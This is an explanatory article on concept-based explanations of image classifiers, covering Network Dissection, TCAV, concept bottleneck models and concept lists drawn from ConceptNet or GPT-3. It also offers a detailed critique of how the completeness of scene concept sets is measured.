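# Concept-based explanations of vision models and whether their concept sets are complete

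## Explaining an image classifier in terms of concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in words that people would use to describe a picture. When a classifier labels a photograph "bedroom", the explanation might point to a bed and a lamp. Older explanations shade the pixels that contributed most to the result and leave the reader to work out what they depict. A concept here is any property of images that people can name or recognise, such as an object, a part of an object, a material or a texture. Beyond that, definitions vary, according to a review by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) set three conditions instead of defining the term: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, they should resemble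 one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter to the prediction.

An explanation's concept set is the set of concepts it may use. Researchers want this set to be complete, but they do not all define completeness the same way.

### What the classifier computes

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A neural network computes these scores in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers that an inner layer produces for an image are its activations. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the early work, a layer consists of units (also called filters or channels). Each unit repeats one small calculation at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map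 over the image.

To explain a trained network, researchers usually split it in two at a chosen layer. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the model as f = g ∘ h, where h turns the image into activations and g turns the activations into scores. Researchers using concept methods look for concepts in the output of h and then examine how g uses them.

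Scene classification is the task of assigning a photograph to a kind of place, such as a bedroom, kitchen or corn field. The standard list of scene categories comes from the SUN dataset. It started as 70,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place", and merging synonyms reduced these to 900 categories. *Places* (2016) adopted the list for its image database, on which many scene classifiers are trained. Scenes suit concept-based explanation fairly well because a room consists of many things that already have names.

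### Four ways of linking concepts to a network

The simplest approach names single units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) runs a large set of labelled images through a network and finds, for each unit, the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The region above that level is the unit's active area. The method compares this area with the area that an annotator outlined for each concept, using intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a unit is active on 200 pixels, the outlined lamp covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, then the union has 400 pixels and the score is 0.25. The method adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing, names the unit after its best-scoring concept, and counts it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04. For example, one unit in a network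 that classifies places detects table lamps.

The 0.5% rule keeps the active areas small, which limits how high a unit can score. For a concept that fills a tenth of all pixels, the score could not exceed 0.05 even if the unit were active nowhere else. The threshold of 0.04 is therefore stricter than it looks, although two areas of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their pixels. Human ratings are a better measure of how good the names are. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret at all, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels for such units.

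In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) went from naming units to explaining predictions by training a linear classifier on the units' summed activations. The classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum, so each unit's contribution can be calculated, and the explanation shows the units that contribute most. In one example, the classifier mislabelled a photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

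A concept may also spread over many units, so *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents it by a direction in the activations, called a concept vector. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user gathers pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped group. For each zebra photograph, the method, TCAV, computes the derivative of the zebra score along this vector, which shows whether a very small step towards "striped" in the activations raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. If the step raises the zebra score in 90 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9, regardless of the size of the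 increases.

Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images also yields a vector. They therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ reliably from 0.5. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) also notes that a classifier trained separately on a network's activations may pick up a correlation with the concept that the network doesn't use. TCAV only partly addresses this problem. It takes the derivative of the network's own output, but the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are far from perpendicular, so a step along one also moves along the other.

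Both methods require the user to think of the concept first. Ghorbani and colleagues developed an algorithm, ACE, that finds concepts using the network's own activations. It takes some 50 images of a class, cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, and passes every segment through the network on its own. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo came out as important, but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and when Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images, they found a jersey in 48. ACE can thus find concepts that few people would have thought to test, but it does not name them. When 30 participants described such groups in one word, 56% on average chose the most frequent word or a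 synonym of it.

Later methods replace the clustering with factorisation. *CRAFT* (2022) and an earlier method called ICE arrange the activations of many images, or pieces of images, in a large table of non-negative numbers. They approximate this table by the product of two smaller tables, one containing the concept vectors and the other the amount of each concept in each image. The approximation is rarely exact, and the concept set does not account for the part of the activations it misses.

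Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the model instead. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from that list alone. For knee x-rays, it predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For birds, it used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify which of 200 species was shown. A radiologist who thinks that a bone spur the model has predicted is an artefact can correct that entry and see how the prediction changes.

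The restriction did not reduce accuracy much in these two tasks. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, they misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The 19.9% is for models whose two stages were trained together, which can adjust their concepts to suit the final task. With separate training, the error was about 24%. The method needs concept labels for the training images. Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe later variants that take the list of concepts from ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge), common English words or a language model, and measure each concept with a model that relates images to text.

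The field began with these four designs, all from 2017 to 2020, which dealt mostly with convolutional networks and concepts chosen or named by people. Current work focuses more on large pretrained models and concepts found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to the image model DINOv3, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses them to build a bottleneck on the image-and-text model CLIP, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines how interpretable their output is.

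### The labelled images: ADE20K and Broden

The method learns what a concept such as a lamp looks like from a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels that is separate from the classifier's training data. The main probe dataset for scenes is ADE20K. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes its 20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and 3,000 test images, chosen to cover the 900 SUN categories. A single expert outlined and named everything in the images, adding new words to the vocabulary as needed, and ended with 2,693 classes of objects and background material and 476 classes of parts. An average image contains 19.5 separate objects from 10.5 classes. Every image also has a scene category, so one can look up how often each object occurs in the dataset's bedrooms, for example.

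The labels are good for this kind of work but not exact. When the same annotator relabeled 61 images after six months, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. The rest differed because the annotator drew an outline differently, gave an object a different name ("truck" instead of "car"), or missed an object in one of the two rounds.

Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden dataset for Network Dissection. It merges ADE20K with four other collections to add materials, textures and more parts, and it labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names. The table in the paper lists 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours, a total of 1,376, although the papers report 1,197 classes. Either way, the vocabulary is finite, and a unit that responds to something outside it, such as "the corner of a room" (an example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues), gets a low score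 or a wrong name.

### Four questions about one bedroom

*Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) discusses a photograph of a bedroom that a network classified as a utility room. The concepts found in the network's activations included armchair, floor and wall, but not bed. Guan and colleagues blame the error on an incomplete concept set. They consider a set complete if it covers the core concepts that define the scene, which they draw up with the help of ConceptNet. For a bedroom, these are bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp.

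However, they introduce the problem as whether the concepts are sufficient for the prediction, which is a different question. The 2024 review by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues also calls a set complete if it is sufficient for the task. "Sufficient" can mean that the concepts should lead to the right answer for the task, "bedroom", or that they should reproduce this model's output, "utility room". An explanation of the model needs the second kind of sufficiency, which Kůr and colleagues call model completeness. It is how well one can recover the model's outputs from the concept scores alone, where a concept score is a number for how strongly a concept is present according to the activations.

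Kůr and colleagues distinguish this from attribution completeness, which holds when the contributions credited to the concepts, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the model's output. A reader who wants to know why the model classified an image as a bedroom probably has a fourth question, which is whether the set contains the concepts the model relies on. A model relies on a concept if changing only that concept changes the output.

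The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical classifier shows. Suppose its bedroom score is 5 if a bed is visible and 1 if not, and that in all the available photographs a nightstand stands beside every bed and nowhere else. The set containing only "bed" reproduces every score, its contributions add up (a baseline of 1, plus 4 for the bed), and it identifies what the model relies on, but it covers only one of the seven core concepts. The set containing only "nightstand" also reproduces every score, and its contributions also add up, but it does not identify what the model relies on, since removing the nightstand from a picture and leaving the bed would not change the score.

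The set of cabinet, armchair, floor, wall and lamp covers five of the seven core concepts, but it cannot reproduce the scores, because a living room may contain all five. The contributions assigned to these concepts can still add up to the score. If a bedroom photograph has a score of 5 and the baseline is 1, assigning 0.8 to each concept gives the correct sum, even though none of the five has anything to do with the result.

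Contributions can also fail to add up to the score when the concepts are the right ones. If the classifier instead gives a score of 4 when a bed and a lamp are both visible and 0 otherwise, the two concepts determine the score exactly, and the model relies on both. In an image that shows both, removing either one lowers the score by 4. If each concept is credited with the drop its removal causes, the contributions total 8, twice the actual score.

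The same doubt applies to the misclassified bedroom. If the network's activations carried no trace of the bed, a list without "bed" is an incomplete description of a bedroom but may correctly explain why the network predicted "utility room". If the activations did carry a trace of the bed and the method missed it, the list is also wrong about the network. Comparing the list with the core concepts gives the same result in both cases.

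## Drawing a scene's concepts from a commonsense knowledge graph

To check whether an explanation leaves out part of a bedroom, researchers need a list of what a bedroom contains. They could write such lists themselves, but a scene classifier may have 365 categories, and two people would write different lists. A knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by named relations, gives everyone the same starting point. ConceptNet is the usual choice for everyday knowledge.

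### How ConceptNet is built

ConceptNet is a graph whose nodes are words and short phrases, joined by labelled links. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) writes each link as a triple, so "a dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). ConceptNet has 36 core relations, including IsA for the kind of thing something is, UsedFor for its purpose, and AtLocation for where people find it, as in (bed, AtLocation, bedroom). Most relations have a direction, so swapping "bed" and "bedroom" in that triple would make it false.

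Version 5.5 had over 21 million links and over 8 million nodes, of which about 1.5 million were English. These totals are a poor guide to how much it holds about a scene such as a bedroom, because 18.1 million of the links came from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, which mainly contributes a large vocabulary in many languages. Much of the everyday knowledge comes from smaller sources, including Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected simple facts from volunteers, and a group of games designed to get players to supply such facts.

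A ConceptNet node stands for a word, which may have several meanings. "Lead" is one node for both the metal and a dog's lead. The entry for "beds" (*en beds*) lists "mattress" and "rest" as related terms, but also "flower" and "garden". Singular and plural have separate nodes, so a query for one does not return everything attached to the other. Speer (2021) explains on the project's blog that version 5.7 added labels for word senses where a source provides them, but that much of the data still consists of ambiguous words.

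Each link also has a weight. In reply to Liu's (2015) question on the project's mailing list, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Speer said that a link gets a higher weight if several people or sources assert it. The weight is a sum over the supporting sources, and the developers set each source's share ad hoc in the code that imports it. In ConceptNet, the statement that a stapler is at a desk has 27 contributors and a weight of 10.58, while the statement that a lawn mower is in the garage has 15 contributors and a weight of 8.0.

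A high weight therefore means that many people thought of the fact. It does not measure how often the object is in the room or whether a photograph would show it. There is also no agreed weight below which to discard a link. A mailing list user who had worked out from the code that default weights ran from 0.25 to 2, depending on the source, asked about a cutoff in 2018 and got no reply.

### Looking up "bedroom"

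Turning the name of a scene category into a list of visual concepts takes four steps: looking up the name, choosing which relations to follow, cleaning the results, and matching the remaining words to something that can recognise them in an image. The table shows the result of the first step for "bedroom", from the *en bedroom* entry in ConceptNet 5.8 (May 2020).

| Relation | Entries for "bedroom" |
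|---|---|
| AtLocation (things in a bedroom) | dresser, mirror, closet, wardrobe, blanket, pillow, armoire, comfortable pillows, condom, pillow case, bureau, carpet, chest, cloth, comforter, lamp, night stand, on/off switch, pillowcase, birth control pill, and more |
| PartOf (parts of a bedroom) | bed |
| HasA | chairs; a floor; walls, a floor and a ceiling |
| IsA | 12 entries, including "room", "where people sleep" and "a significant part of the house" |
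| UsedFor | 11 entries, including "sleeping", "privacy" and "gather guest coats" |
| HasProperty, MadeOf | none |

The AtLocation row gives the 20 entries that ConceptNet displays before a link to more. "Bed" is not among them, although ConceptNet does contain it. DICE, a database at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that rates everyday statements, lists a bed as found in a bedroom and cites ConceptNet as the source. A list of things located in a bedroom that kept only the first 20 entries would therefore include "condom" but not "bed". Using ratings from another database would not necessarily fix this, since DICE scores the bed at 0.77 for plausibility but only 0.02 for typicality, compared with 0.58 for the typicality of a chest of drawers.

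Some of the entries, such as privacy, cannot appear in an image, and sleeping appears only if someone in the photograph is asleep. A birth control pill is visible, but it is tiny and usually in a drawer. A light switch is in plain view, but it fills so few pixels that a network may never respond to it. The list therefore has to be cut down to concepts that a classifier could detect in an image of the room.

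A query can also miss facts because a contributor phrased them unusually. The entry for "beds" has "usually in a bedroom" under IsA, as if it were a kind of thing. ConceptNet has a separate node for the phrase "found in kitchen". *en found in kitchen* lists 19 things, including a sink, a stove, an oven and "a sppon", but a query for "kitchen" does not collect them from that node. ConceptNet does attach Kansas and a breadbox to "kitchen" as its locations, and "default location mug" as a type of kitchen.

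Cleaning removes some of the noise. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) delete duplicates, leading articles and any concept longer than three words. These rules have mixed results on the bedroom entries. The word limit rightly removes "a significant part of the house" but keeps "where people sleep". "Pillow case" and "pillowcase" both remain because they are spelled differently. The word limit also removes "walls, a floor and a ceiling", the table's only mention of walls or a ceiling. A person reading the entries would split that phrase into three concepts.

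For the last step, the researcher can look for each word among the labels of a probe dataset such as ADE20K. Different words often refer to the same object. ADE20K has the label "chest of drawers, chest, bureau, dresser", so three of the 20 entries above are one concept. "Wardrobe" and "closet" also share a label. These groups of synonyms come from WordNet, which also links each entry to broader categories. The researcher can therefore count every outlined armchair as a chair, a seat and a piece of furniture, which gives more concepts without any new labelling. If the dataset has no label for a word, the researcher can drop the concept, find new pictures of it, or use the image-and-text model CLIP, which accepts any phrase.

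### Five relations chosen for objects

The choice of relations matters more for scenes than for most other classes. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the best-known use of ConceptNet to choose concepts, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turn a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. They compute a score for each concept from the network's activations and train a linear classifier on the scores. To get the concepts, they look up each class in ConceptNet and follow five relations: hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. These give, for example, whiskers and sharp claws for a cat, a bumper for a truck, and animal for a dog. They then use CLIP's text encoder to turn each phrase into a concept vector, so no one has to label images with concepts.

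For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, this produced 206 concepts. The bottleneck classified 83.3% of the images correctly, compared with 77.7% for a bottleneck whose concepts came from labelled images and 88.8% for the original model. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, there were 527 concepts, and the corresponding figures were 60.0%, 52.0% and 70.1%. The improvement cannot be credited to ConceptNet alone, because the labelled list for CIFAR-100 had only 170 concepts and its bottleneck measured them with vectors derived from example images instead of text.

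Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ConceptNet only for classes of objects. Their third dataset, COCO-Stuff, consists of photographs of whole scenes, but the task was to recognise 20 kinds of object in them, such as wine glasses. The five relations suit objects because the features that identify an object, such as a cat, mostly belong to the object itself. People recognise a bedroom, however, largely by the movable things in it. ConceptNet records those under AtLocation, which isn't one of the five relations.

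The bedroom query shows how much this leaves out. Following the five relations and cleaning the results by Tětková and colleagues' rules yields a bed, chairs, a floor and several phrases for the room itself. These results include only two of the seven core concepts that Guan and colleagues name for a bedroom, the bed and the floor, or three if "chairs" counts as "armchair". The bed is included only because ConceptNet happens to have an entry, probably from WordNet, that treats it as part of the bedroom. The 20 displayed AtLocation entries add the lamp and the nightstand, and splitting up the long phrase adds the wall. A cabinet is still missing, unless a wardrobe counts as one.

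AtLocation does not separate objects that are distinctive of a room from those that are merely in it. ConceptNet's entry for *en living room* includes a fireplace and a television, but also a chair and a sofa bed. A chair does little to distinguish a living room from a bedroom. The relation records that an object can be in a room, but not how much more often it is there than elsewhere. ADE20K can supply those frequencies.

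### Pictures, names and distances from a graph

A knowledge graph can supply example images as well as words. Tětková and colleagues use graphs to find the images that methods like TCAV need to compute a concept vector. Their main experiments use WordNet and Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Each Wikidata item has its own number, which separates the fruit apple (Q89) from the company Apple (Q312). A user who types "house" chooses between the building, the television drama, the style of dance music and the House of Representatives. The system then shows examples, and the user can move up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage" until the pictures match the intended idea. The images come from Wikimedia Commons, the media archive linked to Wikidata.

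Tětková and colleagues report that concept vectors computed from such images are accurate and robust to changes in the data. They also find that a concept and its sub-concepts in the graph tend to have similar vectors in the network. This is some evidence that networks organise these concepts roughly as the graph does, at least along the "kind of" relation. This evidence does not extend to the location relation, since a bed is not a kind of bedroom and there is no reason to expect the two to look alike.

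Concept induction works in the opposite direction, from the network's behaviour to a name. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on ten of ADE20K's scene categories. For each unit in one layer, they collected the images that activate it strongly and those that activate it weakly. An algorithm then searched a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the objects in the strongly activating images but not those in the weakly activating ones. They then searched the web for new pictures matching the proposed name and checked whether the unit responded to them. Network Dissection can only choose a name from its own list of labels, whereas this method can propose a broader or related term that nobody used in labelling the images. It still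 starts from the image labels, so it cannot name something that the annotators overlooked entirely.

A graph also gives a rough distance between two concepts that aren't directly linked. Speer and colleagues turn ConceptNet into a table with a row and a column for each term, where each cell holds the total weight of the links between two terms. They then compress each row to 300 numbers, so that terms with similar neighbours end up with similar numbers. One could use these numbers to check whether the concepts found in a misclassified photograph are closer to "bedroom" or to "utility room". But two concepts can be closely related without one being found in the other. Bathrooms and kitchens are closely related to bedrooms, yet a bath and a stove in a photograph would hardly suggest that it shows a bedroom.

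### Lists written by language models

Many researchers now get concepts from a language model instead of the graph. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 three prompts for each class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader classes it belongs to. For a bedroom, the second prompt covers roughly what AtLocation contains and the five relations leave out. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers for all classes. After filtering, this gave 2,202 concepts for Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories.

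They also built the same models with ConceptNet lists, following Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and put both lists through the same filters. This is the most direct comparison of the two sources:

| Dataset | Accuracy with GPT-3 list | Accuracy with ConceptNet list |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.62% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 74.31% | 2.19% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.68% | 42.49% |
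| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 71.95% | 71.52% |

The collapse on birds happened because ConceptNet has no useful entries for names such as "Groove billed Ani". ConceptNet works best with common single words, so Oikarinen and colleagues split longer names and looked up each word. For "great white shark", this brought in concepts for "great", "white" and "shark". By the same rule, "corn field" becomes "corn" and "field", and concepts for the separate words are unlikely to describe the scene well.

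Still, the ConceptNet list lost only 1.2 percentage points on scenes. If it was built from the five relations, as following Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggests, it lacked most of the furniture. The loss was probably small because the classifier can use any concept from the pooled list. A lamp that never came up for "bedroom" is still available if it came up for another class, and the classifier can also combine concepts that have little to do with the room. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the ConceptNet lists describe scenes well. The quality of the list also has little effect on the accuracy of such models. On ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues switched off each of their five filters in turn, and in four cases accuracy stayed between 71.88% and 71.93%. Without the filter for near-duplicate concepts it fell to 70.90%, and they think this may be because the training procedure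 worked less well with the much longer list.

The filters are meant to make the explanations readable. They remove phrases longer than 30 characters, names too close to a class name, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP responds to weakly on the training images, and concepts that the network's activations cannot reproduce well. For CIFAR-10, they reduced 177 concepts to 142. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

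The check with CLIP is supposed to remove concepts that the images do not show, but it also removes some that they do show and keeps some that they don't. On CIFAR-10 it deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset has many images of horses, deer and dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds less strongly to such low-resolution images. On Places365, "good acoustics" passed every filter and received a weight in the final classifier, alongside concepts for a stage and an orchestra. Acoustics are not visible in a photograph, so that concept's score measures something else, perhaps the look of a concert hall.

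Tětková and colleagues object that language models are not always reliable and do not give the same answer twice. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the second point by generating their ImageNet concept list again. The new list had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%. But the explanations of individual images did change. The models built from the two lists gave different weights to the concepts they shared and used some different concepts for the same image. Part of the explanation for why a model chose "bedroom" therefore depends on which run of GPT-3 supplied the vocabulary.

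A fixed release of ConceptNet returns the same entries every time. Tětková and colleagues recommend knowledge graphs because experts curate them, which is true of WordNet but less true of ConceptNet. Volunteers and players of games supplied much of ConceptNet's everyday knowledge, and it still lists Kansas as a place to find a kitchen.

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) compares GPT-3's concepts with concepts taken from human-written text in WordNet and Wikipedia. GPT-3's concepts gave better accuracy when the classifier had one training image per class. With more images, they were worse by less than one percentage point on average. Human judges rated GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet higher. One reason may be that the concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia lay closer to the class names in CLIP's text representation, so they more often restated the name than described the thing.

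The procedure has changed little since. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) replaces GPT-3 with GPT-4 but still asks for important features and things commonly seen nearby, limits concepts to 30 characters, and checks them against the images. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that an automatic list may lack important concepts and suggest combining it with input from a human expert. Their own ImageNet model made errors for this reason, confusing two species of spider because no concept in the list distinguished them.

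### Whether objects define a scene

Both kinds of list are based on the idea that a scene is the sum of its objects. This idea is fairly plausible for a bedroom but less so for a corridor or a coast, and vision scientists have questioned it in general.

*Modeling the Shape of the Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2001) presents a model that sorts photographs into categories without identifying objects. It describes each image by five properties of the space as a whole: how natural it looks, how open it is, how rough or fine its texture is, how strongly its lines converge with distance, and how rugged the ground is. The model estimates these from the coarse pattern of edges and textures across the image. Photographs of the same kind of place have similar values for the five properties. A street and a highway may both contain cars and a road, but they differ in openness. This shows that identifying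 objects isn't necessary for telling such categories apart, though people may still use objects to do so. The model dealt with outdoor scenes, where layout varies more than it does between a bedroom and a living room.

In *Visual Scenes Are Categorized by Function*, Greene, Baldassano and colleagues (2016) studied how people group scenes. In about five million trials, observers judged whether two images belonged to the same category. The more often they judged two categories to be different, the greater the distance between those categories. Greene and colleagues then tried to predict these distances from several kinds of information, including the objects in the scenes, the features of a convolutional network, and the actions people could perform there, taken from a national survey of how Americans spend their time. Distances based on actions correlated with the human distances at 0.50,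 compared with 0.39 for the network's features and 0.33 for objects. The highest correlation possible, given the noise in the judgements, was about 0.76.

These are correlations, and actions go together with objects, since people sleep where there are beds. But actions alone explained nearly half of the variance that all the predictors explained together, so objects cannot account for all of it. A list of every object in a bedroom could still omit part of what makes people call it a bedroom.

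ConceptNet does include information about function, such as sleeping and storing personal items for "bedroom", and cooking dinner and eating meals for "kitchen". These entries are under UsedFor, which is not one of the five relations, and a researcher looking for visual concepts would delete most of them anyway because a photograph of an empty room does not show them. ConceptNet covers layout less well, since none of its 36 relations is specifically about the shape or openness of a space. HasProperty could in principle record that a corridor is long and narrow, but it has no entries for "bedroom".

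## Core concepts and how far a network's concepts match them

Guan and colleagues use ConceptNet and a labelled dataset to list the core concepts of each scene, and measure how many of them a network detects in an image. They then use the lists to explain the network's errors and improve its accuracy. Most of their experiments use ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and a version of ADE20K with 22,210 images and 1,105 concepts.

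### Two kinds of core concepts

The scoping core concepts of a scene are R ∩ C, where R is the set of concepts that ConceptNet relates to the scene and C is the set that occurs in its labelled images. For a bedroom, this excludes "privacy", which no annotator can outline. It also excludes a guitar left in one of the rooms, unless ConceptNet connects guitars with bedrooms. Guan and colleagues do not specify which ConceptNet relations they follow. Their bedroom list contains a lamp and a nightstand, which ConceptNet has under AtLocation, so they probably used more than the five relations that researchers use for objects.

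Identifier core concepts are meant to distinguish one scene from another. To choose them, Guan and colleagues start with the scoping core concepts and add the scene's two most common labelled concepts, whether or not ConceptNet includes them. They then keep the concepts that occur in at least p% of the scene's images. They use the same p for every scene and choose the highest value at which no two scenes have the same set.

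Suppose walls occur in 95% of bedrooms, 95% of hotel rooms and 96% of corridors; beds in 90% of bedrooms and 92% of hotel rooms; and lamps in 60% of bedrooms and 75% of hotel rooms. With p at 80, bedrooms and hotel rooms have the same set, {wall, bed}. Lowering p to 75 adds lamp to the hotel room's set, so all three scenes have different sets. The bedroom's identifier core concepts are then wall and bed, although hotel rooms have both. Guan and colleagues' rule only ensures that the sets as a whole differ, although they describe the concepts as uniquely suited to a scene.

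Adding the two most common concepts probably brings in generic ones, such as wall and floor for most rooms. Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, sampled 50 images from each of 16 ADE20K scenes and found walls in 15 of them.

Guan and colleagues cite a sociology article, Stanojević and Kozorog's *Towards a Definition of the Concept of Scene* (2013), for the idea that a scene has core elements. That article is about scenes in the sense of "music scene", and it defines a scene by communication around core or important "things". It therefore doesn't support the claim that a kind of place has a core set of objects. The two definitions still work without the citation, but they are then based only on what ConceptNet contains and what the annotators outlined.

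### Reading the concepts from one image

Network Dissection names a unit after the concept that best overlaps its active area across the whole dataset. Guan and colleagues compute the overlap within one image instead, because they want to explain individual predictions. They collect the concepts from all units of a layer and call them the learned concepts of that image.

Three rules for collecting concepts were tested. The loosest accepts every concept that has any overlap with a unit's active area. The strictest accepts only the concept with the highest overlap for each unit. The third finds each unit's highest overlap score and uses the lowest of these as a cutoff for all units. A single unit whose highest score is near zero can bring this cutoff close to zero, which is probably why this rule gives almost the same results as the loosest one.

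All three rules depend on the annotators' outlines of objects in the image being explained. If nobody outlined a lamp in a photograph, the lamp's overlap with every unit is zero. The learned concepts can therefore include only things that people marked in that photograph.

The loosest rule should include nearly all of them. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units. If each is active at 0.5% of positions, as in Network Dissection, two or three units are active at the average position, so nearly all outlined objects would overlap at least one unit's active area. Large surfaces are the most likely to be included. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues loosened the activation level in Network Dissection, units were linked to colours, textures and large regions instead of specific objects.

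Even a concept that overlaps highly with a unit can be a poor name for it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines one unit in the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The concepts with high overlap included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", but these looked rather unlike the images that activated the unit most.

### Three measures of the match

Guan and colleagues compare the learned concepts L with a scene's core concepts K in three ways. Consistency is the share of core concepts that the network has learned, |L ∩ K| / |K|, and corresponds to coverage of the scene. Similarity is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either set, |L ∩ K| / |L ∪ K|. Difference is the number of learned concepts outside the core set divided by the number of core concepts, |L \ K| / |K|.

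A bedroom has seven core concepts: bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp. If the learned concepts are armchair, floor, wall, lamp and window, four of them are in the core set, so consistency is 4/7, or 0.57. Together the two sets contain eight different concepts, so similarity is 4/8, or 0.50. Only window is outside the core set, so difference is 1/7, or 0.14.

Every learned concept is either in the core set or outside it, so consistency and difference add up to |L| / |K|, which is 5/7 here. This sum depends only on the sizes of the two sets, which matters for the main result.

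### Wrong predictions and the size of the core set

When a network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room, one might expect the learned concepts to fit a utility room better than a bedroom. Guan and colleagues count how often this happens among misclassified images. The table shows the share of these images in which each measure was higher for the predicted scene than for the true one, using the loosest rule for collecting concepts. ConceptSHAP, their baseline from earlier work, searches the activations for concepts that are enough to reproduce the predictions.

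| Core set | Consistency higher | Similarity higher | Difference higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping core concepts | 78.5% | 69.9% | 87.3% |
| Identifier core concepts | 51.4% | 29.6% | 69.3% |
| Ten most common concepts of the scene | 43.0% | 42.8% | 19.1% |
| ConceptSHAP | 51.9% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Guan and colleagues treat higher numbers as better in all three columns and conclude that scoping core concepts explain errors best. But the last column does not fit their reasoning, because they write that the learned concepts should differ more from the true scene than from the predicted one, while their formula counts the images in which the concepts differ more from the predicted scene.

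The row for the ten most common concepts confirms that they applied the formula as printed. If every core set has ten concepts, consistency and difference add up to the same total for both scenes, so when one is higher for the predicted scene, the other is lower. The last column would then also show 43.0% if it counted images with a lower difference for the predicted scene. It shows 19.1%, so it must count images in which the true scene matched better.

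For scoping core concepts, the first and last columns together show the influence of set size. In at least 65.8% of the errors (78.5 + 87.3 − 100), both consistency and difference were higher for the predicted scene, so their sum was higher too. Since the learned concepts are the same in both comparisons, the sum can only be higher if the predicted scene has the smaller core set.

A small core set can score higher than a large one even if it shares fewer concepts with the image. Suppose a bedroom has 40 scoping core concepts and a utility room has 8. The network has learned five concepts in a photograph, of which four belong to the bedroom's set and two to the utility room's. Consistency is 4/40, or 0.10, for the bedroom and 2/8, or 0.25, for the utility room. Similarity also favours the utility room, at 0.18 to 0.10, and so does difference as defined in the table, at 0.38 to 0.03. All three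 measures would count this image as a success, even though it shares twice as many concepts with the bedroom.

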